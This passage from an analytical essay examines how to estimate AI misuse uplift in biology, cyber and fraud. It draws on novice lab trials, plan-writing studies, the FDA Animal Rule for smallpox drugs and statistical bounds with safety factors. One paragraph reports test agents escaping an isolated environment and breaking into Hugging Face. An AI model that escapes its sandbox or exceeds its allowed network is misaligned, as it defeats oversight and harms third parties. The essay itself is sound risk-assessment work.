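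Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The forecasters' median estimate was 0.7% when asked to suppose that a later trial had found that 25% of people with models succeeded, against 5% without.

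These answers are useful because they estimate numerically how results on safe tasks translate into real harm, which no trial has measured. They are opinions, though, and they are hard to interpret because the question covers accidental laboratory releases as well as attacks. Better-equipped novices would probably have little effect on accidents at professional laboratories. If such accidents make up most of the 0.3%, a doubling of the total would imply that the risk of a deliberate attack had much more than doubled.

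### Why real uplift could be larger or smaller

Participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. For example, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model work out why an experiment failed. Participants could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks. Companies may also build tools that make a model more useful to beginners.

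People who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells. Practice with a chatbot may not help much, or the heaviest users may have been the people who were stuck.

The work in the trial was also easier than an attack would be, because the organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Both groups benefited from this, so it could bias the measured uplift in either direction. The trial will understate the model's value if the model is good at helping people to set up a laboratory, since the trial left out that step. If the model is useless for that step, most novices would fail there with or without it, and the trial will overstate how many extra people it enables.

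Members of the comparison group could read online forums, but they could not post a question, send an email or ask a friend. A real novice could do all three, so the trial may have compared models with a weaker alternative than people have.

### Missing skill or wrong advice?

Models that outscore virologists on written tests did little to help novices complete laboratory work. One common explanation is that this work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn through apprenticeship. If this is the main obstacle, improving the written advice will not help novices much.

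However, the models often gave participants incorrect advice, including the wrong materials and the wrong method for one of the tasks, according to a SecureBio and RAND reanalysis of their conversations (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, November 2026). The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

The trial's results suggest that wrong advice explains at least part of the failure. Growing cells requires careful handling, yet more than half the novices without a model managed it, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Far fewer people than expected succeeded at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right components. People with models first requested materials sooner than the others did, but were about as likely as the others to request the right ones.

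An expert might have noticed these errors, but a novice usually can't, and may not know which details to mention when asking for help. Benchmark questions hide this problem because experts write them in technical language and include the relevant facts. This is one reason a model can do very well on a virology test and still be a poor guide for a beginner.

How long the trial's result remains reassuring depends on why novices failed. A lack of practical skill would hold them back however good the models' answers became, but a newer model might not make the same mistakes. The reanalysis doesn't show that novices would now succeed, since they would still have to carry out the advice. Hindustan Times reports that Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, which could test this directly. The median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of people with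 access to models to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

### A task that is too easy or too hard

The Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a much smaller study of practical work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of those with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of those without it.

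With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. A second attempt narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that four of five people eventually succeeded with the model and three of five without it, but their account of the individual attempts adds up to only two successes without it. Staff also helped people who were stuck, so neither group's success rate shows what novices could do alone.

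Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, because a model can't add much if most people succeed without it. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. The Active Site trial illustrates the opposite problem, which is that a study needs a very large number of participants to detect an effect if almost nobody can complete the task even with AI. Both teams therefore recommend looking at intermediate steps, where results are more mixed. But progress through the early steps of a procedure is a weaker sign of danger than finishing it, especially if one late step stops nearly everyone.

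### Studies of written plans

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found much larger effects than Active Site did. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute reported in December 2025 that non-experts using models are almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet.

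The two results can both be true. The institute's figure is for writing a protocol, which language models tend to do well, while Active Site counted people who had finished the physical work. The institute also says novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model. Without a success rate for similar novices who had no model, we can't tell how much of that success was due to AI.

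Amazon ran one of the largest studies of this kind. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) analysed plans by 527 people with at most some undergraduate training in the subject. The participants planned fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and they fell into three groups:

- One group planned without Amazon's unreleased model and then revised the plan with its help.
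- One group planned without the model and then stopped.
- One group had the model from the start.

This design lets researchers distinguish help with creating a plan from help with improving one. In all, 67 specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Amazon counted uplift as material only if some measure of quality rose by a statistically significant amount, and by at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model, and it no longer exceeded the threshold in a further test.

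The specialists rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The quality of a model's explanations is therefore a poor guide to how much they help, because people who can find good explanations elsewhere gain little from another one.

Amazon's standard also makes uplift hard to find. A model that greatly improved new plans but did nothing for existing ones would not meet it, although an attacker might need help only with new plans. In at least one of the four subjects, the two effects were both statistically significant but in opposite directions. The company also used a statistical correction that reduces false alarms but misses more real effects. These choices are sensible for confirming that uplift exists, but less suitable for showing that it doesn't.

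Gupta and colleagues say the most fundamental limitation of their study is that nobody carried out the plans, so the specialists could only estimate what would have happened. But the study covers practical matters that laboratory trials leave out, such as acquiring resources and avoiding the police. This is valuable because, as a SecureBio researcher says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the operational side of biological weapons is less well understood than the laboratory side.

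Active Site's participants did physical work but didn't plan a crime, and Amazon's only planned one. No study has followed the same people through both, so the studies taken together don't cover a whole attack.

Most of this research is also about beginners. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that people with PhDs who used its models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than people who had only the internet. But every protocol contained an error serious enough to make the experiment fail. An expert might notice and correct such an error during the work, so this test could understate how much a model helps skilled people. They might also follow bad advice and lose the time they had saved.

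### Cyber ranges and real networks

In cybersecurity, evaluators can get closer to the real task because they can build a copy of the target. The UK AI Security Institute has a simulated network that an AI agent (a model that can take a series of actions with software tools) tries to break into and move through. Evaluators can repeat the attack many times, give each model the same network and record how far it gets. According to Transformer, the institute found in December 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling every eight months.

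Evaluators decide which flaws the network on a range contains, how soon an alarm goes off and whether anyone responds to it. Critics can therefore always object that the evaluators made things too easy, though the network could also be harder than most real ones. A success rate on the range is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how often the same model would get into a real company.

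In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's defences weren't designed for a test, so the same objection doesn't apply to this breach. A single success shows that such an attack is possible. The breach also showed that agents may go beyond the network they are supposed to attack, which evaluators can't observe on a test range that works as intended.

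The incident is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen. To estimate a rate, we would need to know how many times agents had a similar opportunity and either failed or did not try. We also can't calculate uplift from it, because there was no human attacker whose performance we could compare with and without the model.

A criminal using a public product would face filters and monitoring that may be absent from a developer's own tests, and might not be able to afford as many agents. But a criminal could choose a more harmful target and would have a reason to continue after breaking in. So although the breach is strong evidence of the agents' capabilities, it is weak evidence of what people could get them to do.

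### Fraud and persuasion

Online fraud is easier to simulate than an attack on a network because much of the work consists of writing messages. UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports more than 20,000 tests on 14 models, covering romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. In these tests, 88.5% of the responses scored low on whether a criminal could use them directly. Between 5% and 7% looked ready to use or showed some specialised insight, and almost all of these came from open-weight models whose safeguards had been weakened or removed.

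UK AISI concludes that the models provide limited practical help with fraud. I put more weight on the small share of useful responses than on the average, since a fraudster can choose the most helpful of the 14 models. Refusals also count as low scores, so the average reflects the safeguards as well as the models' abilities. The tests had no victims, so they can't show whether better messages would bring in more money.

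Persuasion studies can include the people being persuaded. Many ask participants whether they have changed their minds, but some participants will say yes to please the researcher, or will forget the argument by the next day. A 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford measured donations of real money. A donation costs the giver something, so it is better evidence of influence than an answer on a questionnaire.

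This outcome is very close to the harm done by manipulative fundraising, but further from the harm done by election interference or large-scale fraud. Voters hear from the other side before polling day, and a bank may warn someone who is about to transfer their savings. A manipulator also has to get people's attention first, whereas study participants have already agreed to take part.

### Using one trial to calibrate cheaper tests

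Developers release models too often for researchers to run a large trial on each one. SecureBio suggests using a few good trials to find out which benchmarks predict uplift, and calls such benchmarks "correlates of uplift". The term comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is something easy to measure, such as an immune response, that helps to predict whether a vaccine will work. For AI, the method would go roughly as follows:

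1. During a trial, record what participants ask, how the model answers and where each person fails.
2. Identify the points at which the model helped someone to succeed or led them astray.
3. Find or write benchmark questions that test the model on those points.
4. Check that differences between models on these questions match differences in uplift.
5. Give the questions to each new model and use its score to estimate uplift.

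Rodriguez and colleagues have started on this by looking for bad advice in the Active Site conversations and comparing it with newer models' advice. Checking the scores against uplift is harder because it requires trial results for at least two models, and preferably many more. Active Site's participants could switch freely between models from three companies, and received new ones as they came out. The trial therefore produced one estimate for all the models together, which can't show how uplift changes as benchmark scores rise.

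Suppose a model scores 40% on the chosen questions and has an uplift of 1.4 in a trial, while a later model scores 60% and has an uplift of 2 (these numbers are invented). A straight line through the two results would predict an uplift of 2.6 for a model that scores 80%. But if lack of manual skill is by then the main obstacle, uplift could stay at 2. If the 80% model avoids the one mistake that had been stopping most people, uplift could rise far above 2.6. SecureBio acknowledges that such jumps may be impossible to predict.

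The calibration also depends on keeping the models from the trial available, so that evaluators who later write a better benchmark can test those models on it. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend using fixed versions of models because a company may otherwise update its model halfway through a study, which makes it unclear what the study has measured.

Even a good calibration will become outdated. Once new models get nearly every question right, the benchmark can't distinguish between them. If developers train their models on similar questions, scores may rise without any increase in practical help. People may also start using models in new ways, for example through agents that operate laboratory equipment, and a trial of people typing questions into a chatbot provides little evidence about such uses. The comparison group's tools will also improve as ordinary search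 engines add AI. The same model could then provide less uplift than it did in the original trial, even though people who use it do just as well as before.

As models improve, a finding of large uplift should stay valid longer than a finding of little or none. If one model helps novices a great deal, a more capable successor probably could too, unless its safeguards are better. An older model's failure to help is much weaker evidence about its successor. This is a particular problem for the Active Site trial, whose main result is that mid-2025 models did not help very much.

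METR proposes running trials twice a year, which would keep the calibration fairly recent, but publication adds a delay. Active Site's results appeared about six months after the last laboratory session. If every trial took that long to publish, evaluators relying on the latest one would be using evidence between six months and a year old.

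## How drug regulators decide when the human trial is barred

Drug regulators have long faced a version of this problem. A smallpox treatment would be valuable if someone released the virus, but doctors may not infect volunteers to test it, and there are no patients to treat because vaccination eradicated the disease decades ago. In 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before a company can sell it, adopted the Animal Rule for such drugs. The rule lets a company show that a drug works by testing it on animals.

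### What the rule requires

The rule covers only products that counter lethal or permanently disabling biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear substances. It applies when exposing volunteers would be unethical and studying people after an accident or attack has not been feasible. Companies can't use it if the FDA could approve the product by another route. The FDA expected perhaps one application every three years.

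FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002) contains both the rule and the agency's replies to its critics. The animal studies must establish that the drug is "reasonably likely to produce clinical benefit in humans", and FDA will rely on them only under four conditions:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents or reduces that harm.
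2. The product works in more than one species expected to respond as humans would, or in one species that researchers know well enough to predict the human response.
3. The outcome measured in the animals is clearly related to the benefit wanted in people, which is usually survival or the prevention of serious illness.
4. Data from animals and people allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

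One commenter wanted FDA to drop the condition about mechanism. FDA conceded that it doesn't normally require an understood mechanism. Doctors used quinine and the smallpox vaccine before scientists accepted that germs cause disease, and a company with good human trials has to show only that its drug works. But a company without such trials needs some reason to expect the animal results to carry over to people, and understanding the mechanism helps provide one.

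Another commenter thought independent studies in a single species should be enough. FDA replied that repeating a study makes the animal result more credible but not more relevant to humans, and that many treatments had worked in animals and then failed in people.

FDA's reviewers, not the company, decide whether a human trial would be unethical, and in difficult cases they can consult ethics boards and outside experts. The company must still establish the drug's safety in the usual way, which for most of these products means giving it to human volunteers.

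Approval brings three further requirements. The company must study the drug in the field once an emergency makes this feasible and ethical, and must include a plan for this study in its application. It must accept any limits on distribution or use that FDA considers necessary for safety. It must also prepare information telling patients that the evidence of effectiveness came only from animals. After a hearing, FDA can withdraw approval if a later study fails to confirm the benefit or the company does not pursue that study diligently.

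### A smallpox drug approved on animal evidence

Tecovirimat, made by SIGA Technologies and sold as TPOXX, blocks a protein that the smallpox virus and its relatives need to spread between cells. The FDA approved it on 13 July 2018 as the first drug for treating smallpox, according to the agency's *Medical countermeasure news alert* (2018). The review article *From neglected to notoriety* describes the evidence as preclinical studies, including four in primates with lethal infections, and safety data from 359 healthy adults.

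*Effects of Treatment Delay on Efficacy of Tecovirimat* (Russo, Grosenbach and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of this kind. The researchers infected macaques with a lethal dose of monkeypox virus, which is related to smallpox and causes mpox, and began treatment one to eight days later. Of the 54 animals assigned to tecovirimat, 49 survived, compared with two of the eight on placebo. Every animal treated within five days survived. Three of the six due to start on day 8 died, two of them without receiving a dose.

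To conclude from such studies that tecovirimat would save people with smallpox, the FDA had to extrapolate from monkeys to humans and from one virus to another. CenterWatch's *Tpoxx (tecovirimat)* reports the label's caveats that nobody has determined the drug's effectiveness against smallpox in humans and that survival rates in the animals may not predict survival in patients.

### Two trials in people with mpox

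When mpox spread around the world in 2022, researchers could compare tecovirimat with a placebo in patients who were already ill, without infecting anyone. *Tecovirimat for Clade I MPXV Infection in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (Ali, Alonga and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the PALM007 trial. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of STOMP, an international trial. In both trials, neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. Together, the trials covered the two main branches of the virus, clade I and clade II.

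| | PALM007 | STOMP |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | Clade I | Clade II |
| Patients assigned to tecovirimat | 295 | 275 |
| Patients assigned to placebo | 302 | 137 |
| Main result with tecovirimat | Median of 7 days until lesions resolved | 83% recovered by day 29 |
| Main result with placebo | Median of 8 days | 84% |
| Rate of recovery with the drug relative to placebo (95% confidence interval) | 1.13 (0.97 to 1.31) | 0.98 (0.74 to 1.31) |

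Neither trial found that the drug sped recovery, although both intervals include a modest benefit. According to another review, *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026*, two further placebo-controlled trials also found no benefit.

The placebo groups were essential. In PALM007, 1.7% of patients died, compared with 4.6% of mpox patients in the country in 2023. If every patient in the trial had received tecovirimat, the drug might have got the credit for the difference. But CIDRAP's *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients* reports that five people died in each group, and the researchers suggest that better supportive care may explain the low death rate.

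### What the trials show about the animal evidence

For smallpox, FDA had to extrapolate from animals to humans and from related viruses to the smallpox virus. The mpox trials tested the step from animals to humans, with the same or nearly the same virus, and did not show the large benefit seen in monkeys. This matters most for regulators in the EU, the UK and Japan, which had approved tecovirimat for mpox itself based on animal data, according to the review *Monkeypox Virus*.

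However, the monkey studies that supported approval measured survival of an infection that kills most untreated animals, while the trials measured recovery from a disease that most patients survive. With five deaths in each group, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of death rates in PALM007 is 0.3 to 3.5. Even if the drug had prevented two-thirds of deaths or tripled them, the trial would probably not have detected it. STOMP could also provide little evidence about severe disease, because its original design, described in *Current Clinical Trials for the Monkeypox Virus*, gave the drug to everyone with severe illness or a badly weakened immune system, leaving no placebo group for comparison.

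Patients may also have started treatment too late. In *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026) infected 32 monkeys and divided them into four groups of eight, three of which began treatment on day 2, 5 or 9 while the fourth got no drug. Starting on day 2 or 5 greatly reduced the number of lesions and the amount of virus in the blood, but starting on day 9 did little. Patients entered PALM007 a median of six days after their symptoms began, and STOMP a median of eight days after.

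Rössler and colleagues also found that lesions took about as long to heal in every group, even when the drug had prevented most of them. If people respond similarly, healing time was a poor outcome to choose. The researchers acknowledge that they are speculating about the human trials. SIGA paid for their study, and its employees helped to design it and interpret the data.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. PALM007 patients who started treatment within a week of their first symptoms did not clearly benefit either, though a week may already be too late. In the 2018 monkey study, treatment begun as late as day 7 still improved survival, so a delay that removes the benefit for skin lesions might not remove the survival benefit, which matters most in smallpox. The dose may also have been too low. CIDRAP reports that 35% of PALM007 patients had less of the drug in their blood between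 doses than the minimum thought to be effective. However, patients with higher levels did not heal faster.

Researchers knew before the approval that delaying treatment weakened the drug's effect in monkeys. But they could not learn from monkeys how late real patients would arrive or how much that would matter.

In a commentary quoted by CIDRAP, Timothy Wilkin, who also worked on STOMP, writes that the Animal Rule may remain the best option for drugs against terrorist threats, but that PALM007 should "inject a note of caution". This seems right, since the trials should lower our confidence that tecovirimat would work against smallpox but don't show that it would fail. Results from one drug also aren't enough to estimate how often animal results carry over to people.

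### Would similar conditions work for AI?

An AI regulator could copy much of the Animal Rule's structure. It could allow substitute evidence only where a bridge study is barred, set conditions for accepting that evidence, and require developers to plan follow-up studies before release. The reliability of such a rule would depend on how closely AI misuse resembles the cases the Animal Rule was written for.

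**Mechanism.** FDA could rely on the fact that related viruses need a similar protein. The equivalent for AI would be an account of what stops people from completing the dangerous task and which of those obstacles a model removes. Researchers have not agreed on such an account even for the safe tasks in the Active Site trial, and a detailed one for a real weapon would be an information hazard. Even a well-understood mechanism isn't enough, since scientists knew what tecovirimat did to the virus, but the drug didn't help patients heal faster.

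Repeating the Active Site trial would be like repeating an animal study in the same species. Running trials on several quite different safe tasks would be closer to FDA's requirement for more than one species, because researchers could see whether uplift carries over from one kind of work to another. But biologists choose a species partly by comparing its illness with the human one, and for smallpox they had centuries of doctors' records of the disease in people. AI researchers have no comparable record of people attempting the dangerous task with and without a model.

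Adults with smallpox would take tecovirimat twice a day for 14 days, a dose chosen to match what worked in animals. Attackers, however, decide for themselves how much to use an AI model. They can use it for months, run many copies or connect it to better tools, so a trial that allows eight weeks of access can't show what more access would do.

An approved drug is a stable product. The tecovirimat that patients took in 2022 was the same molecule FDA had approved in 2018. An AI developer can keep a model's weights unchanged, but it usually replaces the model long before a slow study ends, and outsiders can make even an unchanged model more capable by building new software around it. Approval of an AI model would therefore need an expiry date or a requirement to retest after important changes.

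The FDA, which is independent of the drug companies, decides whether the human trial is barred and whether the animal evidence is good enough, usually after consulting an advisory committee. At the leading AI companies, executives make the corresponding decisions about their own products before release. This difference is the easiest to remove, since a legislature could give the decision to a public body. That body would still rely heavily on studies funded by developers, as the FDA relies on studies funded by drug companies.

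FDA's plan to confirm a drug's effect later through field studies works because patients fall ill whether or not the agency approves the drug. Investigators can give half of them a placebo without anyone causing an outbreak. For AI misuse, the corresponding field evidence would be a mass-casualty attack that the model's release might have helped to cause. Investigators would also have no comparison group.

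Confirmation was slow even for tecovirimat. PALM007 was published almost seven years after the approval, and it tested the drug against a different disease. AI developers can learn faster about frequent, smaller harms such as fraud, especially from a staged release. They can also withdraw a model whose weights they have kept private, much as FDA can withdraw an approval.

### Indirect evidence of benefit or of low harm

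The most important difference is that the Animal Rule lets a company use indirect evidence, from animals, to show that a drug helps, whereas an AI developer has to rely on indirect evidence to show that a model will not contribute to a catastrophe. The drug company still has to test in people whether the drug is harmful. The AI developer can observe the model's benefits directly, in the work of students, doctors and programmers.

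A mistake about tecovirimat would therefore have very different consequences from a mistake about an AI model. If tecovirimat turns out not to work against smallpox, governments will have wasted money on it, and some patients may miss a better treatment. These losses could be serious in an outbreak, but the drug itself is unlikely to hurt many people. In PALM007, 72.9% of patients on tecovirimat had an adverse event, compared with 70.5% on placebo. If an AI developer wrongly concludes that a model will do little harm, the victims may be people who never used it.

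A weak study also hurts a drug company but can help an AI developer. A drug company whose trial finds no clear difference from placebo has failed to show that its drug works, so it has a reason to make the trial large enough to detect a benefit. An AI developer can present a finding of no clear uplift as reassurance, and a small trial is more likely to produce that finding. The main Active Site result would be a failure for a drug but might seem reassuring about an AI model. A rule-out standard, under which precautions apply unless the evidence excludes the dangerous capability, would remove much of the developer's advantage from a weak study.

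AI safeguards are a closer match for the drugs that the Animal Rule covers. A classifier, for example, is meant to reduce harm, and developers test it against hired experts instead of real attackers. If a developer adds the classifier to a model it would have released anyway, wrongly believing that it works may do limited damage, as with an ineffective drug. But if the developer releases the model only because it trusts the classifier, the same mistake could be catastrophic. In that case, the evidence for the classifier should meet the standard we would want for a claim of low harm. Toxicologists face that kind of claim when they estimate a safe human exposure from animal studies. They divide the dose that appeared harmless by uncertainty factors, because people may not respond as the animals did.

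## Bounds and safety margins for the step nobody has measured

An uncertainty factor is a rule of thumb for a gap that researchers can't measure. Before choosing one, an analyst can work out how much they can learn about the gap from existing data. Economists call this partial identification. A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions confine it to a range but not to a single value.

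Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, summarizes the logic as "assumptions + data → conclusions". He advises researchers to start with assumptions that are easy to believe and report the resulting range of conclusions, even if it is wide. They can then show how much each stronger assumption narrows that range.

Unanswered survey questions are a simple case. Suppose 80 of 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 48 of them say yes. The share of all 100 who would say yes is

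P(yes) = P(yes | answered) × P(answered) + P(yes | silent) × P(silent).

The survey supplies everything except P(yes | silent), the share of people who didn't answer who would have said yes, and that could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall share of yes answers therefore lies between 48% and 68%, a range 20 points wide because 20% of the answers are missing. An analyst can report exactly 60% by assuming that the silent people resemble the others, but the silent people may have stayed silent because of what they would have said. Surveying more people won't narrow the range if a fifth of them still don't answer.

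The Active Site trial had missing outcomes too. Thirteen people in the group with models and 12 in the other group left early or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted them as failures. If all 13 had stayed and succeeded while none of the 12 did, the success rate with models would have been 3.4 times the rate without. In the opposite case, it would have been 0.23 times. Neither extreme is plausible. Counting dropouts as failures makes sense if real novices also give up, but it makes less sense for a determined attacker.

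A confidence interval covers only sampling error, the variation that arises from which people researchers happened to recruit, and it narrows as the sample grows. It leaves out uncertainty about the step nobody has measured. A worst-case bound is the highest value a quantity could take given the data and the stated assumptions, and it may stay high however many people take part.

Analysts can combine bounds with a safety margin. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) estimates how well untried ways of matching reviewers to papers would work. It fills in missing scores first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest, and widens the resulting range to allow for sampling error.

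A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the measured level at which a developer acts and the level thought to be dangerous. If a developer believes a model becomes dangerous once 50% of novices can complete a proxy task with its help, the developer might strengthen safeguards once 30% can. Two people who agree on a worst-case bound may still want different margins, because the choice also depends on how much they care about avoiding each mistake, strengthening safeguards too late or too early.

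### An invented example with two stages

All the numbers in this example are invented. An attacker must complete two stages. Without AI, 6% of attackers complete the first stage, which researchers can study through safe tasks. Of those attackers, 10% complete the second stage, which researchers can't study. The chance of completing both is 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006.

Data from a trial then limit the model's uplift on the first stage to at most 2.6 times, roughly the upper end of the Active Site interval, so the chance of completing that stage with the model is at most 0.156. The chance of completing both stages depends on what we assume about the second.

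| Assumption about the unmeasured stage | Highest chance of completing that stage | Highest chance of completing both | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.156 | 26 times |
| Uplift is no larger than on the measured stage | 0.26 | 0.041 | 6.8 times |
| No uplift | 0.10 | 0.0156 | 2.6 times |

All three conclusions use the same data, and the tenfold difference between the first and the last comes entirely from the assumption. Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility states that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. A developer that presents the trial's 2.6 as the most its model could add to the risk of an attack has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the model gives no help with the second stage. When researchers use an untenable assumption to extend a result, Manski calls it "wishful extrapolation". The developer could defend the assumption with evidence,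 for example that the second stage depends on equipment that a model can't help anyone obtain.

Even the middle assumption needs evidence. The UK AI Security Institute found almost fivefold uplift on writing a virus protocol, well above what Active Site estimated for a typical laboratory task. A cap on uplift for the written task based on the laboratory result would probably have been too low.

A larger trial of the first stage would be of limited help. Even if it showed that uplift there was exactly 1.4, the highest chance of completing both stages, with nothing assumed about the second, would still be 0.084, or 14 times the baseline. Rough evidence about the second stage could help more. If researchers could show that no more than half of attackers would complete it even with the model, the original bound of 0.156 would fall to 0.078.

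The figure of 26 times also depends on the 10% success rate without AI, which nobody has measured either. Let a and b be the chances of completing the measured and unmeasured stages without AI, and let u be the cap on measured uplift. With no assumption about how much AI helps in the unmeasured stage, the highest overall chance is ua, and the highest ratio to the baseline is ua / (ab) = u / b. If b were 1% instead of 10%, the ratio would rise to 260, but the highest overall chance would stay at 0.156. A decision owner should therefore ask for both the ratio and the overall chance.

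Even the first row of the table holds only if every attacker has to pass through the measured stage. If the model gives attackers a way around that stage, 0.156 is no longer an upper bound. The cap of 2.6 likewise holds only if the trial got as much out of the model as attackers would.

### Are such wide ranges any use?

The table shows only the top of each range. With no assumption about the second stage, the bottom is zero, because the model's advice there might be so bad that everyone who followed it failed. The data therefore don't establish whether the model helps or hinders. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect are often uninteresting in practice because they include an effect of zero. Manski reports that the statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose a similar method for surveys in 1954, later thought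 its results too large to be useful.

A wide range can still settle some decisions. If the decision owner would accept a 0.156 chance per attempt, she doesn't need to know anything about the second stage. If she would reject even a 0.0156 chance, she doesn't need to know whether the model helps at that stage. If her limit falls between the two, she knows which assumption to investigate, and she needs a rule for choosing an action from a range of probabilities.

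Several studies can also narrow a range together, provided they measure the same thing. In an example from Manski, the data on three clinicians' patients put the chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 0.5 to 0.6. The first range, though the narrowest, does not affect the result. Evaluators could do the same with trials of different safe tasks, but only if they had reason to think uplift was equal across the tasks. If the ranges had no value in common, that assumption would be false.

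### When nobody succeeds

In some trials, nobody will complete the task. Surgeons face the same situation when an operation has had no serious complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind them that if an event has not happened in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30.

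The rule follows from the chance of seeing no successes. If each person succeeds with probability p, all n people fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p as roughly 3/n. With 100 volunteers and no successes, the upper limit on p is 3%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 volunteers, almost 200 times as many as Active Site recruited.

The limit applies only to people like the volunteers, doing the same task under the same conditions. Suppose 300 undergraduates attempt a safe laboratory task with a model's help and all of them fail. The upper limit for similar undergraduates is 1%. But suppose one in ten attackers belongs to a group the trial left out, such as trained technicians. The trial sets no limit on their chance of success, so the worst-case success rate for attackers as a whole is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 11%. Testing a million more undergraduates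 would reduce this only to 10%. And if the dangerous task differs from the safe one, the trial alone sets no limit for anybody.

An upper limit is also a poor best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) instead, which gives 0.4% for 100 cases. They describe a hospital that changed its sepsis care and then had no preventable deaths among 50 patients. A national audit had put the rate at 1%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, which could make the new care look worse than the old, while their formula gives 0.8%. A developer could make the same mistake by comparing the upper limit for a new safeguard with the average failure rate of an old one, and so keep the old safeguard only because it had a longer record.

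### Tenfold factors in toxicology

Toxicologists usually set a limit for people by dividing the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals by an uncertainty factor of 100. If that dose was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, the limit for people is 0.5. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, trace this practice to two scientists at the FDA, who proposed it because nobody could ethically test toxicity on people. Experts later explained the 100 as two factors of ten, one in case people are more sensitive than the animals and one in case some people are more sensitive than others.

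Martin and colleagues argue that the people who introduced these safety factors chose 100 arbitrarily and meant it as an adequate margin, not the worst case many people assume it represents. A toxicologist who later divided the factors into smaller parts admitted that limited data would support a factor of ten just for differences in how animals and people absorb and process a chemical. He still kept the total at 100, noting that regulators would then not have to re-evaluate every chemical. The starting dose may not be harmless either, since a small animal study can miss a substantial effect. Toxicologists generally want an added risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000, but according to Martin and colleagues nobody can say whether the factor achieves this.

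The European Food Safety Authority takes a more favourable view of uncertainty factors. Its new guidance (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*) describes them as tending to be conservative. It keeps the factor of 100, partly because changing a number used worldwide would require international agreement, but recommends that an international expert group review its basis. Under the guidance, assessors should replace the default with good data on the specific substance when they have them, and may depart from the default if they explain why.

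A default like this is useful even if its size is partly arbitrary. Regulators set it before they know which product it will affect, so a company can't negotiate it case by case. They can also reward research by lowering the factor when the evidence is better. An AI regulator could similarly require a large margin from a developer that had only benchmark scores and a smaller one from a developer that had run a good trial with people.

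Because safety factors multiply, adding several can make a limit far stricter. EPA, the US environmental regulator, has traditionally added more factors when studies were short or when even the lowest dose tested caused harm. Three additional factors of ten would turn 100 into 100,000 and reduce the limit in the example from 0.5 milligrams to 0.0005.

The size of a combined safety factor also depends on an assumption about how the errors are related. If each of four factors of ten is large enough to cover 95% of cases, multiplying them gives 10,000. When the errors are independent, centred on no error and lognormally distributed with equal width, they are rarely all large at once, so a combined factor of 100 already covers 95% of cases and 10,000 covers about 99.95%. When the errors share a cause and rise together, covering 95% of cases takes the full factor of 10,000.

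An AI regulator might want one safety factor for the difference between volunteers and attackers, and others for the study's safe task, its limited time and the tools that outsiders may build. Together, these factors could make the threshold so strict that every model exceeded it, including models that had been public for years without apparent harm. The threshold would then be useless for deciding which models needed stronger safeguards.

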